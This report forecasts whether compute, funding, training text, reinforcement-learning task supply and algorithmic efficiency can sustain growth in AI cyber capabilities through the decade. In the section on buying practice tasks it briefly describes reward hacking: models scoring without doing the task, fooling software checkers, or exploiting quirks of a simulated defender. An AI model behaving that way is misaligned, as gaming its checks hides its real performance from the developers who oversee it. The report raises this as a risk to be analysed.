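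The size of a single site is a related limit. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is growth of about 3.3 times a year, faster than the chip supply but slower than training compute. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

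If Meta then used all of Hyperion for one eight-month run at 40% utilisation, the run would reach about $3 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, or $6 \times 10^{28}$ with 8-bit arithmetic. On the fivefold trend, the largest runs of September 2028 would need almost $9 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Unless someone opens a larger site first, developers will have to link several sites to stay on trend.

Linking data centres for a single training run seems feasible. Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Its 2024 forecast also found that connections between sites could carry enough data for runs of at least $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they resort to linking distant ones.

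### Longer lead times

Even if every bottleneck can be solved, the solutions take longer as projects grow. This is the main argument in Epoch AI's case for expecting a slowdown, which is based on spending up to mid-2025. Its table of lead times, slightly condensed here, shows what a company has to wait for at each level of investment.

| Investment in compute by one company | Main thing to wait for | Lead time |
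|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to 30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI thinks investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in training compute all at once, because nobody knows what the return would be. They could in principle do so and avoid waiting for each stage in turn, but they are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide about the next one. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait.

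In mid-2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for the longer lead times moves the date to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times could grow much less, perhaps by only four months for each tenfold increase, and that determined builders can beat the usual schedule, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

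This appears to contradict *AI in 2030*, in which Epoch AI expected existing trends to continue until 2030, partly because the two analyses measure different things. The case for a slowdown concerns a company's total stock of compute, but allows for one or two more years of fivefold growth in training compute as companies devote more of their stock to training. *AI in 2030* considers individual training runs and examines whether anything clearly prevents the trend from continuing. It found that developers and chipmakers had already planned the spending needed until 2028, and treated investment after that as the main uncertainty.

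Company spending doesn't show the slowdown so far. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold rate used in the argument. But much of the capacity they paid for in 2026 came from projects begun a year or two earlier. If OpenAI's spending of about $50 billion in 2026 kept tripling, it would pass $300 billion in 2028, the level at which new chip factories are needed according to the table. To open in time, those factories would already have to be under construction. Nothing so far refutes the argument about lead times, but it won't be properly tested until around 2028.

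### Delays inside a single run

A training run can't go arbitrarily fast, even with unlimited chips. The chips must use one batch of text to update the model's weights before they can start on the next. Within each batch, data pass through the network's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards, and chips lose time exchanging results. Each batch therefore takes a minimum amount of time.

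Developers can get round this by using larger batches, so that each step processes more text. Beyond the critical batch size, the extra text adds little, because it mostly repeats information from the rest of the batch about how to adjust the weights. Training a larger model then takes more steps, each of which adds a delay, and the run still has to finish in a reasonable time.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast put this limit between $3 \times 10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$ FLOP for the hardware of the time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, training runs would reach it between late 2030 and early 2033. Faster connections between chips or a different network layout could raise the limit. This is the technical limit least likely to affect a cyber forecast for the rest of the decade.

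### Can the companies pay for it?

The cost of training a frontier model has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar has been improving by 49% a year. Together these account for roughly the observed fivefold annual growth in training compute. If companies stopped increasing their budgets, training compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would then not happen until about 2040, so the date depends more on spending than on improvements in chips.

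For now, OpenAI and Anthropic are rapidly increasing their spending on compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI forecasts that its data centres will draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

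Some of these plans depend on sites that are mostly unbuilt. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, is due to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were operating in April 2026.

Revenue has grown fast too. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and OpenAI's passed $25 billion in February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Revenue still doesn't cover the upfront cost of the hardware, so the companies rely on outside capital.

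Lenders are funding part of Anthropic's expansion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from selling them, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent another $15.2 billion for five data centres, with similar support from Google. Much of this money was available before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, and Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

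That conclusion seems right for the next year or two. The loans also show that the limit might come from how much debt guarantors can cover. Only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion came without Broadcom's guarantee, and lenders charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Part of the gap exists because the unguaranteed lenders are repaid last. Still, lenders committed most of their money relying on Broadcom's finances rather than Anthropic's. Deals ten times as large would need guarantors that could absorb ten times the losses, and the same few suppliers back many of the projects.

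The big technology companies are under financial pressure as well. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their planned capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that this was not enough to meet demand. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use up savings to keep expanding.

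In the longer run, the size of the economy limits how fast training compute can grow. Epoch AI expects worldwide capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers already use most of the world's AI chips, total spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep growing fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise compute would grow more slowly, but it would still grow even with constant spending, because companies would keep adding better chips to those they already have.

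### Limits that people choose

Governments and companies can also slow training deliberately. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend.

Export controls are the clearest example so far. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it also limits China's access to the machines and memory needed to make them. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. However, Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Such controls slow some developers but don't reduce world chip production much, because other buyers want the chips.

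Several governments also impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. These rules add costs and paperwork but don't cap the size of a training run. Rules on land and electricity may have more effect. Federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, and many grid operators process connection requests in the order they arrive, regardless of the project's value. Governments could relax such rules to speed up construction, or tighten them if the public turned against data centres.

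Developers chose to pause some training in 2026 because of safety concerns. A short pause has a limited effect on the trend. If a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year pauses for two months and then resumes the same growth rate, it will have about 24% less training compute at any later date than it would have had without the pause. It can recover some of this because new chips keep arriving during the pause. The year's pauses did not stop new models from appearing. By mid-November 2026, Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the two highest-ranked models on its general capabilities index. A pause long enough to make companies cancel orders for chips and data centres would affect training compute for years after it ended, because new orders have long lead times.

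## Will the supply of training data hold out?

Epoch AI considers a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP feasible by 2030. At the usual ratio of text to model size, that run would need about 800 trillion tokens, while the central estimate of usable public text is 300 trillion. A shortage of text would affect some skills less than others. Models also learn cyber skills from practice tasks, and a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded.

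### How much text is there?

Developers can spend pretraining compute on a larger model or on more text. For every token, training takes about 6 operations for each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters). A small model can't absorb everything in a vast collection of text, and a vast model with little text has too few examples to set its weights well. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, use a rule from Hoffmann and colleagues that puts the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. For a run of $C$ operations, the ideal number of tokens is then

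$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

Because of the square root, a run with five times the compute needs only 2.2 times as much text.

To estimate the supply, Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index to represent the public web. They estimated that it holds about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a total of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

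Much of this text is junk or duplication. They assumed, based on filtering experiments, that developers can use 10 to 40% of it after removing duplicates. They then adjusted the estimate upwards because models can usefully train on the same text more than once. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

### An exhaustion date that moved

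Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues gave a much earlier date in the first version of this work, *Will we run out of ML data?* (November 2022). They predicted that developers would use up high-quality text in about 2024 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. But after polling colleagues, they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only 20%.

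That version counted about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, around half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments by other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text can be better training data than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Training on the same text more than once also turned out to do little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5. In the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

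The date also depends on how developers use their data. They often "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule would give, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock would support a run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP at the 20-token ratio, but only $6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP if developers overtrain by a factor of 5. The table shows when runs would reach those sizes, starting again from an assumed $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in mid-2025.

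| Growth in training compute | Stock used up, recommended ratio | Stock used up, overtrained by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | Spring 2028 | Around the start of 2027 |
| 2.5 times a year | Mid-2030 | Spring 2028 |

These dates apply if all the compute goes into pretraining. If half of it goes into reinforcement learning, they are about five months later on the faster trend and nine months later on the slower one.

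The 2024 date passed without the slowdown it might have implied, and cyber progress sped up at about that time. It's too early to judge the revised date. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two open-weight models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, which pretrained the larger model on 30 trillion tokens and the smaller on 48 trillion, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. If datasets had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, the historical rate in the revised paper, a successor to Llama 3 would have used more than 100 trillion tokens by autumn 2026.

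However, Xiaomi's figures don't show that text is plentiful. The larger model's 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens imply about $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a sixtieth of the largest runs assumed for 2025. Yet it used almost three-quarters as many tokens as the 41 trillion that the 20-token rule recommends for those runs. Leading developers don't publish the size of their datasets, but if they also use far more text than the rule recommends, the earlier dates in the table are more realistic.

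### Stretching the supply of text

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already counts the gain from training on the same data more than once, so repetition can't postpone these dates. In the experiments that Villalobos and colleagues rely on, repetition could at best make a dataset as useful as one 3 to 15 times its size. Reaching the top of that range would take a very wasteful number of passes over the data, so they capped the gain at a factor of 5.

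Developers could also make models larger without adding more training text. In a simple calculation by Villalobos and colleagues, this brings gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. But larger models cost more to run, which matters for cyber agents that use tens of millions of tokens per attempt.

Images and video add less to the supply than their volume suggests. The revised paper puts the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and video at 1,350 trillion, and concludes that this isn't enough to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch AI was more optimistic in *AI in 2030*, suggesting that such data could increase the public stock tenfold or more. With datasets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a tenfold increase would last about two and a half years. It would also help only if models learned something useful from video, which seems doubtful for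 finding flaws in software.

Private messages and closed social media platforms hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, which would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers will get much of it, since using it would violate people's privacy, rival companies control it, and much of it is low quality. Paying people to write doesn't work at this scale. Ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

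Models can write text far more cheaply than people can. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. But a model trained on the output of earlier models tends to lose the rarer features of human writing. If developers repeat this over several generations, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. In some experiments, adding more model-written text brought smaller and smaller gains or made the model worse. Mixing in human text or making the generated text more varied reduces the damage.

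Training on model-generated data works much better when something other than the model can tell good output from bad. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked in a similar way. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems, according to Epoch AI, and it generated trillions of tokens while practising on them. That is roughly 100,000 practice tokens for each human-made token, so a developer with good problems needs very little human text.

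### Buying practice tasks

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of an ordinary website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

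Demand seems to have grown quickly since. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning went from less than a quarter of Scale AI's training work to more than half in about six months. New suppliers keep appearing, and one of them, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

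More suppliers don't guarantee more useful tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Their greatest worry was reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score without doing the task. Tasks with this flaw do more harm in training than in testing, because they teach the model to cheat rather than just giving a misleading result. The problem is probably worse in cyber, because the checker is software, and finding weaknesses in software is the skill developers want to reward.

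A task must also have the right difficulty. A common training method compares many attempts at the same task, so if all the attempts fail or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that task. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time.

This limits how long a task stays useful, and the success curve behind time horizons gives a way to estimate that period. If success falls off gently with task length ($k = 1$), a model succeeds 2% of the time on tasks 49 times as long as its 50% horizon, and 70% of the time on tasks 0.43 times as long. The horizon must grow 114-fold for success on a task to rise from 2% to 70%, which takes 32 months if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. With a steep fall-off ($k = 3$), it takes 11 months. Individual tasks probably pass through this range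 faster, because a model often goes directly from always failing a particular task to always passing it.

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of sales to Chinese developers, reports that environments lose value as models improve, so vendors try to sell each one to as many customers as possible while it is still worth buying. American developers may pay four or five times as much for exclusive use. ChinaTalk suggests that eventually a developer might as well have a strong model build the environment. That would relieve the labour shortage, although someone would still have to make sure that models can't fool the checker.

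### Cyber's head start

Every software flaw that someone has found and fixed can be made into a task. Comparing how the program behaves with and without the flaw can show whether the model found the right one. CyberGym, a benchmark built this way, has 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. ExploitGym has 898, and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench uses 405 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves have exploited.

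These numbers are large for a test but small for training. At each step of reinforcement learning, Xiaomi's models worked on 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. CyberGym has too few tasks to fill even one such step. Mechanize, which makes training environments, has said that a typical run uses a task only a couple of times. If a developer used every task twice and devoted a quarter of each step to cyber, CyberGym would run out in fewer than eight steps, and training on it would make it much less useful as a test.

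Far more vulnerabilities have been found than benchmarks include, and AI is helping to find more. Epoch AI counted over three and a half times as many serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations in May 2026 as in an average month of 2025, though part of the increase came from more spending on the search. Each vulnerability could become a training task once it is fixed, but many of these tasks would resemble ones that models can already solve.

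Programs can also generate tasks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a small model trained on automatically generated Linux security exercises, a task chosen because a program can verify success. A program can generate an almost unlimited number of exercises, but they cover a limited range of kinds. Ten of the 12 test scenarios belonged to families the model had practised on, so the results can't show whether it learned anything about security more widely.

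Checking cyber tasks by program is not fully reliable. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw. ExploitGym needs a second language model to judge whether the first one used the assigned flaw. Both problems can be fixed, but that takes human work for every new set of tasks.

Developers' spending on cyber tasks specifically is unknown. ChinaTalk lists cyber among the fields for which vendors sell environments, and estimates American companies' data sales to Chinese developers at roughly half a billion dollars. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that this estimate covers data labelling in general and does not separate out environments, let alone cyber environments.

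### Tasks that are hard to supply

The strongest models need tasks that are both long and difficult. AISI's Zero Energy range shows how hard it is to make one of the right difficulty. It took five months to build, yet GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed attempt. If the range had been used for training and scored only on final success, neither model would have learned anything from it. Giving credit for intermediate steps would help, but someone would have to define and check those steps, and a model that found an unexpected route might get no credit for it.

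Long tasks also use a lot of compute. Attempts in Xiaomi's training averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used about 500 times as many and cost $168. A training step the size of Xiaomi's, made up entirely of such runs, would cost about $4.2 million, compared with $2.6 million for all the reinforcement learning of Xiaomi's larger model. A few hundred steps would cost more than $1 billion. OpenAI could afford that, and would pay less than the list price by using its own chips, but each step would take most of a day.

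Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that high compute costs justify spending much more on building each task. It assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens per use, which cost $480 at $15 per million tokens, or $2,400 over five uses. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if developers spend more on them. Xiaomi's attempts are fewer and shorter, and would cost only about $30 per use at the same price. The argument is strong for operations as long as Zero Energy, though, because 64 attempts would cost almost $11,000, and it makes little sense to run them on a badly built task to save a few hundred dollars.

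Defended networks are harder to supply as training data than long tasks. A developer could have a second model play the defender and train the two against each other, much as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. But the rules of a board game are exact and complete, while a simulated security team does only what its designers thought of. The attacking model might learn to exploit patterns specific to the simulation, and nobody could tell from its training scores.

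Some outcomes also depend on people's decisions, such as whether an employee finds a message suspicious or whether a manager shuts down a server at the cost of a day's sales. Finding out what people decide can take days, and they learn from the experience, so the same situation can't be replayed 16 times, let alone with 1,568 variations. Language models can simulate these people too, but with the same weakness as the simulated security team.

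### Does general coding fill the gap?

Cyber-specific tasks matter less if models learn most of their cyber skill from other training. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that the danger comes mainly from general reasoning and the ability to write code, so removing examples of attacks from the training data would not remove the capability. ChinaTalk likewise treats selling coding environments as helping to develop offensive cyber skills. Neither source measures how much these general skills carry over to cyber tasks.

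Software and cyber horizons have doubled at similar rates, which fits this view. But the rates could also be similar because developers trained on both kinds of task at once, as Xiaomi did. It trained its models on coding, general office work, visual tasks and cyber in the same run, and reports steady improvement in all four. To measure how much of the cyber gain came from the cyber tasks, Xiaomi would have to train a second copy without them.

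People who sell training are cautious about how well skills transfer between tasks. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning generalises to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations". One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that skills learned from mathematics tasks transfer less well than those learned from other tasks. Both claims suit companies that sell a separate environment for each skill, which is a reason to discount them somewhat. Even so, transfer from programming to finding flaws in programs is more plausible than most, because both require working out what code will actually do.

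If skills transfer well from coding to cyber, cyber training can draw on the much larger supply of coding tasks, but cyber progress will also slow when coding progress does. Cyber progress can outlast the general trend only to the extent that training on cyber tasks adds further gains.

### Cheap feedback and expensive feedback

That extra contribution should be largest where feedback is easy to get. *Minerva* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence. It describes using reinforcement learning to train models for defenders who analyse reports of cyber threats. Four open-weight models improved on average across 12 benchmarks, most clearly on structured tasks close to what the automatic checker could score, and somewhat in broader reasoning about security incidents. This is what one would expect if models improve most at what the checker can score, though the tasks were defensive and did not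 test attacks.

A shortage of text would still affect cyber capability, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task to learn from it through reinforcement learning. A weak base model fails every attempt at a hard task and learns nothing from it. But as a model masters easier tasks, it begins to succeed at some it had always failed, and can then learn from those too. If the tasks get harder gradually enough, cyber skill could keep improving for some time after base models stop improving. A large gap in difficulty would stop this progress, however many easy tasks remained.

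The 2026 results count against a simple version of this prediction, in which performance improves on short tasks and stalls on long ones, because scores on complete attack scenarios also rose steeply that year. However, those scenarios were simulations with a clear end state, so a developer can copy them, run them thousands of times and score them automatically. Feedback on long tasks like these is harder to get than on short ones, but still available. Progress seems more likely to stall on work whose outcome depends on live defenders or ordinary employees.

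Better graders might move that boundary. Xiaomi used 12.7% of its larger model's reinforcement learning budget for grading, in which a model compares several solutions to the same task rather than only checking whether each one passes. It reports gains on web design, where there is no single right answer. A grader can judge a web page by looking at it, but it can't determine from a plan for getting past a security team whether the team would notice.

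AISI's narrow suite is unlikely to reveal this kind of stall. Its tasks, like training tasks, must be checked automatically, so it measures the part of cyber for which training data are easiest to produce. Time horizons on that suite could keep doubling even after progress against live defenders stopped.

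## Can algorithmic progress continue at its recent rate?

If chips or text run short, better methods could make up some of the difference. The rate used so far, an efficiency gain of about 3 times a year, is based on models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates range from 1.6 to 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. Some of the measured progress also depends on growing training compute, so methods would improve more slowly if a chip shortage limited that growth.

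### How much less compute does the same result take?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing models that perform equally well. If the older model took $C_1$ operations to train and the newer one, released $m$ months later, took $C_2$, methods improved at a yearly rate of

$$\left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{12/m}$$

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares two of Alibaba's open-weight models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of $10^{12/7.5}$, or about 40, per year. The newer model also scored higher, so the saving at equal performance would have been larger. But it reasons at length before answering, and uses so many more tokens that it costs more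 to run than the older model. Some of the saving in training compute therefore came from using more inference compute.

"Algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name, because the newer model may be more efficient because of better training data rather than better algorithms, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 language model evaluations. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14), which is 2.8-fold a year. The estimate assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate several times too high. Anson Ho, the paper's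 lead author, concedes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) that the objection may be devastating.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, an early version of Epoch AI's general index. They then related each model's score $C$ to its training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

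Here $k$ is how much capability rises with compute, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods. Comparing large and small models trained with the same recipe, across three generations of Meta's Llama models, gave an average $k$ of 0.168. Among the best models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

A small error in $k$ greatly changes the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, because $k$ divides the exponent. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of about 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20×, and Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. Their full range is 1× to 50× a year.

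Scher measured progress more directly, by tracking how fast the least compute that any model had used to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks fell over time. The median decline across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which reflects how few models each trend line is fitted to. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

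A commenter attributed the high figures to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Scher removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter continued to think the method exaggerates, because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. But the commenter also forecast a 13-fold reduction for the following year, so the two disagreed mainly about how to interpret the numbers.

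A newer experiment gives a much lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Better recipes alone improved it 3.7-fold, and better text alone 12-fold. Their largest runs used $10^{19}$ FLOP, about 50 million times less than is assumed for the largest runs in mid-2025, and the tests were fairly easy.

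| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 study | Models at the frontier, mostly pretraining | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Scher | Matching earlier results, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, a best guess | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |
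| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 times |

Estimates of algorithmic progress may agree without supporting each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about three estimates that all fall between 3 and 4 times a year. One is from the 2024 study, and another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third, from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach and colleagues, is an estimate of how fast algorithms reduce the cost of running a model, not of training one.

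### Matching an old result is easier than setting a new one

Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best models at a given level of compute. It is harder to measure because nobody trains an enormous model with outdated methods for comparison.

Developers catching up to the leader know that the result is possible and can often copy published methods. They can also use distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model, so it does little to help the leading developer improve on its best model. A catch-up rate of 60 times a year would therefore not mean that the best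 models were improving at that pace.

The rate of catch-up affects how soon cyber capabilities spread. A developer might have a sixtieth of the compute behind a frontier model, which is roughly Xiaomi's position relative to the largest runs assumed for 2025. If the compute needed to match a given model fell 20-fold a year, that developer could catch up with the frontier model in about 16 months. If it fell 3-fold a year, catching up would take almost four years. The short lag that AISI found for open-weight models on its cyber tests fits the faster rate better, though some of those models may have used more than a sixtieth of the frontier's compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that catch-up could also slow if leading companies keep new methods and data secret, since smaller developers would then miss some of the gains.

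Forecasting the best models' cyber skills requires the frontier rate instead. In Ho and colleagues' benchmark study, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Algorithmic progress accounted for about 0.3 of that, or a little over half, although its contribution could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the roughly 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models, removing one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, they made training only 7.9 times as efficient, even including the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.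 Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted training 21.7 times as efficient.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with size. Changes made to the Transformer since 2017 helped about equally at every size, but the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they raised the performance the models had to reach. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about $10^{22}$ FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage. The switch to about 20 training tokens per parameter, from a rule that gave large models too little text, contributed another 3.7-fold, and everything else contributed 2.6-fold.

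Together these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the Transformer and the new rule account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 could come from better data or from errors in the extrapolation, which is long because the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP. A somewhat larger or smaller difference between the LSTM and the Transformer would change the totals, but the two innovations would still account for most of the gain.

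If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new inventions is really the effect of a few old ones, which grows as models get larger. A series of increasingly large models with the same modern design becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no progress when measured against ordinary Transformers.

The 63% depends on training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, so the gain from scale is roughly proportional to compute to the power 0.35. We can use this to make a rough estimate of the effect of a slowdown. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become 3 times more efficient, growing scale accounts for a factor of 1.75 ($5^{0.35}$) of the efficiency gain, and new methods account for the other factor of 1.7. The table shows the resulting growth in effective compute.

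| Yearly growth in training compute | Effective compute, if methods improve 3 times a year regardless | Effective compute, if part of the gain needs scale |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 times | 15 times |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 times | 5.9 times |
| None | 3 times | 1.7 times |

When training compute grows only 2.5-fold, the measured improvement in methods falls to about 2.4 times a year, far short of the 6 times needed to make up for the slower compute growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a similar conclusion from figures that run to 2025. If training runs had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months since 2017 instead of every 7, and almost all of that slower improvement would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

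*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which each training budget can benefit from better algorithms only up to a limit. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms became. But the paper also suggests that a lasting compute shortage might lead researchers to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to how much they would find, because leading developers have rarely needed to look for such methods.

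Some evidence also suggests that more scale-dependent methods remain to be found. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which kept growing with compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports new changes to model design whose savings also increase with scale.

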